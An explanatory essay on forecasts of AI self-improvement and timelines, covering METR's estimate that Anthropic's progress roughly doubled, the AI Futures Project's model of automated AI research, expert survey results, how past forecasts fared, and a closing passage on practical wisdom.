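Self-improvement can matter even more. The one-year requirement is eight doublings away. If each takes four months, the total is 32 months. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, because AI is speeding up research, the total is 17 months. If each later one takes 20% more time, because progress is getting harder, the total is 66 months. Past data are little help in distinguishing these cases, since AI has only recently begun to speed up research noticeably. The fourth step therefore probably contributes the most uncertainty, and the third step the next most.

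### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the fourth step is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. A small team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

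The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that the models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since. METR estimates that the new rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

"Twice as fast" makes sense only if one accepts the spacing of the index, which depends on how difficult each test is assumed to be. When METR changed this and other assumptions, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. It was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's index understated the capabilities of its earlier models, making the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

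The change is less clear in publicly available models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that someone looking only at those models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but stresses that this is very uncertain. Other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life".

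Anthropic could remove anything confidential from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR on much of the case, including the reasons for the 80%. METR took no payment, which makes it easier to trust, but it depends on companies for access and acknowledges that it could lose that access if it criticises the redactions.

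In August, Anthropic published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. If Anthropic had wanted to impress investors, one would expect it to claim more than METR did. Anthropic also had a reason to keep its claim below two, because its safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest pace it had sustained before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in July.

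### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much it has sped them up. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Cotra attributes better models to more training compute and better software, such as algorithms that get more out of the same compute. Their effects multiply, so their doublings add. Suppose each used to contribute two doublings a year, for a total of four. Twice that pace is eight doublings, so if compute still contributes two, software has to contribute six, three times as many as before. If software had contributed four and compute two, the total would have to rise from six to twelve, and software would have to go from four to ten, a factor of 2.5. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable,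 but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The next part of the argument concerns what it takes to improve software. Researchers need time to think and write code, but they also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, using a simple formula that economists call Cobb–Douglas:

pace of software progress ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

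With the same experiment compute, doubling the pace takes 4 times the labour and tripling it takes 9 times, which gives her range of 4 to 9.

She adds that ideas get harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner, so AI has to help increasingly just to maintain the new pace. Suppose labour and experiment compute had both been growing by 50% a year, just enough to keep software improving at a steady rate. If software now improves 2.5 times as fast and compute grows no faster than before, AI's contribution to labour has to grow by half every four months. A speed-up of 6.25 at the start would need to be about 9.4 four months later. Cotra's own rough estimate for today is 10.

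Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. This differs from giving each researcher ten assistants, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

The result is very sensitive to METR's estimate. The following figures assume that software and compute contributed equally in the past, and leave out the adjustment for harder ideas.

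| Overall pace, compared with before | Software pace | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

METR would not be surprised by any of these speeds, so its assessment is compatible with a labour figure anywhere from under 3 to 25. The figure also depends on how much of software progress the formula attributes to labour. A software pace of 2.5 times would take 3.7 times the labour if that share were 70% instead of half, and 21 times if it were 30%.

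Cotra notes that her figure of 10 is close to the roughly 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report. This is weak support, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR (2026) criticised the small sample and wording of a staff survey that Anthropic had cited in February, and pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Measuring output can also mislead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were contributing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

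Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered even a fourfold speed-up of all employees' work very unlikely in spring 2026. By Cotra's reasoning, a fourfold speed-up is now the low end. Either AI's help grew very quickly over the summer, or one of the estimates is wrong.

### How the AI Futures model works

The AI Futures Project has built the most elaborate public forecast that includes this feedback. Its model tracks two skills AI needs to take over AI research. One is programming, which lets a company run experiments sooner. The other is *research taste*, the ability to choose good directions and experiments and learn the right lessons from the results. The model divides the future into three stages.

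The first ends with an *automated coder*. At that point a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The original version extended the trend in METR's time horizons to find the date, then adjusted it for changes in compute, staff and automation.

The second ends with a *superhuman AI researcher* (SAR), an AI so good at AI research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human team working without AI. How long this takes depends on how much automated programming speeds up research, how good AI's research taste is by then, and how quickly that taste improves.

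In the third stage, the intelligence explosion either happens or fails. If it happens, AI first reaches what the project calls TED-AI, which matches or beats the leading human experts at nearly every cognitive task, and then superintelligence. The project defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. This is more precise than "greatly exceeds", but it requires measuring performance on every task on an interval scale. The project calls its conversion from skill at AI research to general ability "very rough", so its dates for AI that beats experts at law or medicine are less reliable than its dates for a SAR.

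Whether the third stage is explosive depends on which of two effects is stronger. Better taste gets more progress out of each experiment, but good ideas become harder to find. In the median case of the December 2025 version, if taste alone improved, each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20% longer than the last. The doublings got faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% each took at most about 70% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took two months, ten doublings would take 52 months in the median case, and six and a half months if each took 70% as long as the last. In practice a company would also add compute, so even the median case would be faster than this.

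Some of the model's numbers come from data, and the project describes the rest as "intuitive guesses". Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that he trusted the model's account of the intelligence explosion less than its dates for automating programming, and that he did not trust those dates very much either.

### Later, then sooner

The project's forecasts moved several years later, then earlier again. The dates in the table refer to different milestones, and a SAR is harder to build than an automated coder.

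| Forecast made in | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | superhuman coder | 2027 or 2028 (model) |
| December 2025 | superhuman coder | December 2031 (model) |
| December 2025 | automated coder | late 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| April 2026 | automated coder | mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | SAR | even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | SAR | likely in 2027 (all the forecasters) |

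The first row comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story in which AI automates its own research during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely single year for this, but their medians were somewhat later. A superhuman coder is a somewhat more demanding milestone than an automated coder.

Between April and December 2025, the model's date moved later by as much as five years, mostly because the forecasters changed the model rather than because of new evidence about AI. They had modeled software progress as if it never got harder, and had overestimated how much AI would help before it could do all the programming, partly because of a bug. Correcting these two faults added about two years. Including experiment compute as an input added about one year, expecting slower growth in compute and staff added another, and revising estimates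 of other quantities added the last.

In 2026 new evidence moved the forecasts earlier. METR's new set of tasks showed a faster trend, new models kept to that trend, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. By August the project relied less on time horizons and also extrapolated AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers.

Then METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. One way to get this figure is to add 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's ratio, or 0.72, to 1. The AI 2027 story does not reach that speed until five months later. Earlier in the year, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, had found that measurable progress was running at only about 65% of the story's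 pace.

This was unlikely according to the model. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had put the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 below 4%. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but could not reach a firm conclusion.

They therefore forecast the SAR in several other ways as well.

| Method | Date of SAR |
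|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far its research tasks are automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed per index point | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming software progress can feed on itself | 2027 |
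| The AI Futures model, using only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them depend on data from one company, Anthropic, and some on its employees' opinions of their own productivity. If Anthropic is unusual, or if its staff overrate AI's help, many of the dates will be wrong in the same direction. Still, the first method assumes only that the past year's pace will continue, not that self-improvement will speed it up further.

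The last method has a different problem, which is that it assumes the model is sound. If a weather model gave today's storm a 4% chance, forecasters could predict tomorrow's weather using only the simulations that contain the storm. That is sensible if the model's physics is right. But if the model gave the storm a low chance because its physics is wrong, those simulations matched today's weather by accident and may be no use for tomorrow.

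Overall, Lifland and colleagues think a SAR will probably arrive at some point in 2027, but they did not adopt the February date. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that companies do not deliberately slow down by much, though the forecasters hope companies will and are calling for an industry-wide pause.

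### Google DeepMind's steadier record

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more compute and organisational investment. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, 2026).

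The 88% is compatible with a large speed-up, since people at Anthropic also steer most of the important work. The steady index is better evidence against one, because it shows that AI can write most of a leading company's code without changing the overall pace of progress much. It is also consistent with METR's lower ratio of 1.4 for all developers together.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Google DeepMind, gave a different impression a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Things may have changed over the autumn, or he may have been describing the pace of the company's releases, which can increase without the index rising any faster. A remark in an interview is weaker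 evidence than a company's measurements, so for now Google's record counts against an industry-wide speed-up.

It counts for less against an early date, because one company with a strong feedback loop would be enough to produce the first superhuman AI researcher.

### Compute, experiments and harder ideas

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* questions the assumptions behind the scenario's speed, and its writer expects AI to take substantially longer. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, any part of a job that cannot go faster limits the speed of the whole job, however fast the rest becomes. If human work takes up 75% of the time in an AI research project and waiting for experiments takes up the other 25%, infinitely fast workers would finish it only four times as quickly.

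Cotra's formula has no such ceiling. With a hundred times the labour and the same experiment compute, it gives ten times the software progress, while Amdahl's law in this example gives 3.9 times. With six times the labour, the results are close: Cotra's formula gives 2.4 times and Amdahl's law gives 2.7. We therefore cannot tell from today's speed-up which formula is right.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence against an early ceiling, and it comes from people who saw the internal data. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks, and the finding covers only a year. Companies may also run short of chips, energy or money, which would slow the growth of compute for both training and experiments.

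Forecasters who expect an early intelligence explosion reply that a company with an enormous amount of AI labour would change how it does research. Lifland expects it to turn to questions that need more thought and fewer large experiments. Better research taste also saves compute, because a researcher who picks the right experiment first doesn't have to run the wrong ones. These replies make a hard fourfold ceiling less plausible, but they don't show that the gains would outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In the project's own median case from December 2025, better taste alone did not outpace it.

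### The shape of the curve

The pseudonymous blogger titotal criticized the original model's mathematics in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). In one of the model's main scenarios, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, and the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. titotal objected that there was little evidence for this curve and that assuming it largely determines the result.

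The starting point has little effect on the date on such a curve. An AI with a horizon of 8 hours would reach one year after 23 months, and an AI with a horizon of 28 seconds, about a thousand times shorter, would reach it after 34. If every doubling took four months, the first AI would need 32 months and the second 72. Because the forecast depends so little on what AI can do today, it is hard to correct with new measurements.

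The AI Futures Project still thinks that the trend must eventually bend upwards. If AI one day outperforms people at tasks of every length, its horizon in METR's sense will have no upper limit, and a horizon that doubles at a steady rate never reaches that point. This is a good argument that the curve bends at some point, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun or that 10% is the right figure. In December 2025, replacing the upward curve with a plain exponential made Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder five years later, 2034. With a doubling time of about four months, the plain exponential gave 2030.

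titotal was right that the original model was unreliable, and the project's own corrections support that view. But the corrections made the model expect less help from AI in the early years, and METR then estimated more help than the corrected model had thought likely. A model can have bad reasons for a forecast that turns out too cautious.

Others accept the recent trend but expect it to slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January 2026 update, estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, which companies had started to use much more. When this training takes 1% of the compute budget, a company can increase it twentyfold with little added spending. Once it takes half, doubling it raises total spending by 50%. The commentary therefore expects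 slower growth to return in 2026 or 2027, though its median estimate is still three years to AGI.

Kokotajlo made the same argument in December 2025 and thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. It had not come by November 2026, when METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, but it could still come in 2027. In the first table above, a return to seven-month doublings would move the date for a one-year horizon from 2029 to 2031. Moss fitted several curves to METR's data and found that past data alone cannot show which curve is right.

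### How far apart the odds are

In 2026, before METR's assessment of Anthropic, two people who follow the subject closely gave very different odds that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of AI research without any human involvement at 60% or more in *Import AI 455*. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the chance of full automation at just under 30%, up from its author's earlier estimate of about 15%.

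METR's report narrowed some of these differences. Mowshowitz writes that it moved many people towards earlier dates but changed his own view only a little, since he had already expected a large speed-up. He thinks those who were surprised had made a mistake earlier. He says full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away on a simple extrapolation. Lifland and colleagues call a SAR likely in 2027, but Mowshowitz doesn't say the same of full recursive self-improvement. His reasons are that the estimates could be wrong, bottlenecks could appear, the results could matter less than expected, or the companies could stop.

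## What forecasters expected and what happened

Lifland and colleagues think AI will probably take over AI research in 2027. Larger groups of experts give much later dates for human-level AI. In spring 2026, the median answer from one large panel was still 2050. But that panel and most other people who forecast AI progress in mathematics and programming had underestimated how fast it would be.

### What the main surveys found

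*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an early poll of experts on when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that it would arrive by around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run larger surveys. Its October 2023 survey included 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). A year earlier, 738 researchers had put the 50% point at 2060. AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in 2026.

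The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people every month. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), covers 339 experts, including computer scientists and economists. The panel also includes superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, and members of the public.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports LEAP's newest dates for AGI, from a survey in April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before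 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert put the date at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

An expert whose answers matched all these medians would give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and would not reach 50% until the late 2050s.

| Survey | Milestone | Median or 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | most human jobs, at a typical level | 2040–2050 |
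| AI Impacts, 2022 | every task | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | every task | 2047 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AGI | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | AGI | 2047, if before 2100 |

Forecast dates have not moved much closer, even though AI has changed enormously, but the milestones have become harder. Expecting machines to beat people at every task by 2047 is more optimistic about AI than expecting them to do most jobs passably by then. Surveys of experts also give later dates than some other methods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that prediction markets and models that extrapolate computing power centre on the 2030s.

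In early 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey that asked about methods instead of dates. Of 475 respondents, mostly academics, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), Stanford's long-running AI100 study also reported in November 2026 that scaling was hitting limits. The AAAI respondents' prediction is hard to score because companies have changed their methods as well as scaling them up.

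### How the wording changes the answer

In one version of the 2023 survey's question about full automation, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. In the other version, which asked about every *occupation*, the 50% date was 2116.

The predicted date for automating all occupations should not be later than the date for automating all tasks, because occupations consist of tasks. If machines could do everything a surgeon does, they could do the surgeon's job. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, wonders whether the respondents expect AI to surpass people at everything and then leave the world much as it is for generations. He notes that the gap between the dates also puzzled Grace and colleagues.

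*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains the later date by saying that full automation also requires companies to deploy the technology. But AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* told respondents to consider only what would be feasible, not what people would adopt, though they may have ignored that instruction. The version of the question about occupations also had them think about particular jobs first, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated, which may have led them to give later dates. The change of wording moved the answer by 69 years, which is more than the gap between most optimists and most sceptics.

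*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a survey of US adults and Anthropic employees. In the survey, 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by then. These answers can both be right, since a system might make a discovery in chemistry and still be unable to run a restaurant. But people may also find it easier to imagine AI doing a job whose details they don't know.

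Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Among Anthropic's staff, 91% expect the Nobel-level discovery, and more than half expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their work. They see new models earlier than other people, but they also chose to work at a company whose leaders expect rapid progress.

AI Impacts also varied the form of the question. It asked some researchers for the year when the probability would reach a given level, such as 50%, and others for the probability within a given number of years. Asking for the probability tends to produce later dates. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines the choices involved in turning the answers into one curve. Each researcher supplies only three points, so analysts have to choose a curve to draw through them and a way to combine the curves. If three researchers put the chance of human-level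 AI by 2040 at 95%, 40% and 30%, the mean is 55% and the median is 40%, so the group's 50% date is before 2040 using the mean and after it using the median.

LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of panelists would later choose each scenario as the closest match. The average expert said 23% for rapid progress, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of it happening. The blogger titotal objected in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that an expert who is certain progress will be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, and would answer 20% while thinking rapid progress had no chance of happening. The institute has since corrected its report, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

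### Forecasts that were too slow

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the LEAP panel, scored his own and other people's forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The table combines his results with LEAP's figures and a forecast by Cotra.

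| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 to 3.5 hours (LEAP medians) | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours (Cotra) | about 12 hours in February 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (AI researchers) | apparently September 2026 |
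| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. He expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030.

He gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he did not know whether that would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated equal percentage-point gains as equal progress. Steady progress multiplies the odds of success, as it does on the Epoch index, so going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Suppose a model scores 10% and the odds double every three months. The score rises to 18% after three months and 64% after a year. Someone who extended the first three months in a straight line would predict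 only 43% after a year.

LEAP asked about AGI and time horizons in the same survey. When the survey began on 20 April, METR's record time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which Todd counts as an April result. This exceeded the public's forecast and nearly matched the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

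The experts' answer almost exactly matches the old trend. A horizon of 1.5 hours that doubles every seven months grows to 3.4 hours by the end of December. At the more recent pace of doubling every four months, it grows to 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of 6. Over the longer term, the experts seem to have expected progress to slow down a great deal, which is harder to explain. They gave an even chance that AI would reach 8 hours at 80% reliability by 2030. Even from the 1.5 hours they started with, that is only 2.4 doublings, so each could take about a year and a half.

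Cotra made her forecast on 14 January 2026, when the best model had a 50% horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, but she forecast 24 because growth might have sped up. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. The next month, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a very wide margin of error. The results on individual tasks are better evidence. METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once. In March, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

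The largest error concerned mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher thought that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which a foundation offers a million dollars each, until about 2054. In September 2026 an OpenAI system seems to have solved one of the seven, on the equations of fluid flow, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. He had given only a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027, expecting a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and finding something new. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the breakthrough, and Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

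Other groups had expected this sooner than 2054. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts whether AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. They gave a 60% chance by 2040, but low odds for the next few years. The forecasting site Metaculus has a stricter question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), which requires AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Yet the median forecast of its 17 forecasters in June 2026 was December 2035, so an easier question can't be the only reason for the difference from 2054. The Metaculus forecasters had also seen another year and a half of progress.

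### Forecasts that were too fast

In April 2024, Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. Axios quoted the computer scientist Blake Richards, who objected that no general test of "smart" exists. Another researcher pointed out that a calculator is already "smarter" than people at arithmetic. If Musk meant that AI would be better at every mental task, he was wrong, because three months after his deadline the leading models scored below 1% on the games in ARC-AGI-3, which members of the public could solve.

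AI Forecast Ledger tracks 11 well-known predictions in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By September it had graded five and found only one correct, the prediction that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were Musk's forecast, Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

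One out of five is a poor record, but the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably less careful than most. Grading them as right or wrong also doesn't show how late they were. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, so Amodei looks much less mistaken than Hinton. Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic over the past 18 months. His rule of thumb is that when they promise something within six months, it takes six to 18 months to arrive.

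Todd's rule would multiply the time between a prediction and its deadline by one to three. If it applied to Musk's newer prediction, that AI will be superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027, the date would fall between then and August 2030. But the rule comes from short-term forecasts, and product delays may have little to do with how long it takes to overcome a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve.

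Some predictions are too vague to grade even after the deadline. The investor Nathan Benaich scores his own forecasts in his annual *State of AI Report*, and counts a forecast with several conditions as correct only if all of them came true. By that standard, two of his last ten were right, five partly right and three wrong. The October 2026 edition ends with the forecast "AGI 2027" but, as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, does not define AGI, so next year Benaich could call almost any outcome a success or a failure.

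The economy has changed much less than benchmark scores have. Todd finds no large effects on GDP or employment so far, which is what he and most other forecasters had expected. According to Constantin, the AI100 study concludes that AI "is not yet paying its way". This is compatible with fast-growing AI revenue, since $100 billion a year is only about a thousandth of the world's output.

Small effects on jobs are weak evidence that AI lacks ability, because organisations take time to change how they work. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no milestone a company reaches in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he takes seriously the possibility that recursive self-improvement could break with past patterns. The delay also makes GDP a poor warning sign. If AI became superhuman at most office work next month, GDP would not reflect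 it for some time.

### From benchmark errors to a date for superintelligence

Most of the recent errors in forecasting AI's abilities were underestimates, which might suggest that superintelligence will also come sooner than experts expect. One group of forecasters seems to support this. In a 2025 survey, half the respondents expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, and their combined forecasts for 2025 benchmarks were about right, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They underestimated revenue and overestimated public attention to AI.

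If people who expect human-level AI by 2030 forecast benchmarks better than people who expect it around 2050, the first group deserves more trust, though how much more is unclear. About three-quarters of the forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* had worked on or studied AI, mostly for five years or less, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. They may have been right about the benchmarks because they understood AI better, or because they always expect fast progress and progress was fast that year.

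A date for superintelligence depends on how fast AI is improving and how far it still has to go. The benchmark results mostly correct estimates of the speed. If the LEAP experts chose 2050 because they thought time horizons double every seven months, and the true figure is four months, the remaining 24 years would shrink to about 14 and their date would move to 2040. That is still 13 years later than the forecasts that AI will replace AI researchers in 2027. Moving the date to 2027 would take a much lower estimate of what AI still lacks, or a strong effect from AI speeding up its own development.

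Most researchers expected AI to take decades to solve famous open problems in mathematics, but it has begun to solve them while still making elementary mistakes elsewhere. Their intuition about which abilities are hard for machines was badly wrong, so it would be unwise to rely on it when they say that some other ability is decades away. It would be just as unwise to assume that every remaining ability will be easier than it looks, because forecasters have also made the opposite mistake, as Hinton did when he underestimated what radiologists do.

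Counting the misses also overstates the evidence. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's tasks all measure mathematics or programming, and a single cause, the faster trend since 2024, could explain most of the errors. Because a program can check the answers, forecasters can score these questions early and companies can train AI on such tasks. Nobody has a comparable series of forecasts about whether AI will run a department well or give good advice to a family business.

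LEAP's panel has changed its forecast of AI's impact only slightly. The institute asked the panel twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The second survey closed four months before the Millennium result, so the next one may show a larger change. Forecasters who took full account of that result could still reasonably keep a late date for AGI as LEAP defines it, because the definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation. AI that could prove any theorem would not meet it if it managed people worse than a good manager does.

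## Practical wisdom and how it differs from capability

Managing people well takes *practical wisdom*, which is sound judgment about what to aim at and what to do in a particular, uncertain situation. Whether models will become wiser as they become more capable depends on whether wisdom is an ability that improves with training or requires something beyond ability.

### Cleverness and wisdom

Around 350 BC, Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness, the ability to reach whatever goal one has set. Aristotle praised cleverness when the goal is noble and called it "mere smartness" when the goal is bad. Practical wisdom requires both a good goal and the cleverness to achieve it. He concluded that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

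He also contrasted wisdom with craft. A sculptor who spoils a statue on purpose may be more skilled than one who spoils it by accident, but someone who ruins a friend's life on purpose is not wiser than someone who does it by mistake.

Aristotle thought that wisdom takes experience because knowing general rules is not enough to recognize which case one is facing. In his example, a person who knows that light meat is healthy, but not which meats are light, will do less good than one who knows only that chicken is healthy. He observed that young people can become excellent mathematicians because mathematics is abstract, but that in subjects that depend on experience they "merely use the proper language". Critics of language models make much the same complaint, that the models use the right words without the experience needed to understand them.

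A patient has come alone to hear the result of a scan, which shows a cancer that has spread. Treatment will probably give her a few more years but won't cure her, and a biopsy next week will determine which treatment she needs. She is shaking, and says she hopes it's nothing. Her doctor has to decide whether to tell her everything now.

The doctor uses knowledge to understand what the scan means and how long people with this cancer usually live. He uses problem-solving to find a way to reach a goal he already has, such as starting treatment within two weeks. He needs judgment to decide what matters most in this conversation. He wants to be both honest and kind, and he can't learn how to combine the two from facts about cancer. He may notice that the patient has stopped taking in what he says, and remember that her daughter is in the waiting room and that nothing has to be decided before the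 biopsy. He might then tell her that it is cancer and that it is serious, ask how much she wants to know today, and offer to go through the rest tomorrow with her daughter. If she were about to sign a contract for a job abroad, waiting until tomorrow could be a mistake.

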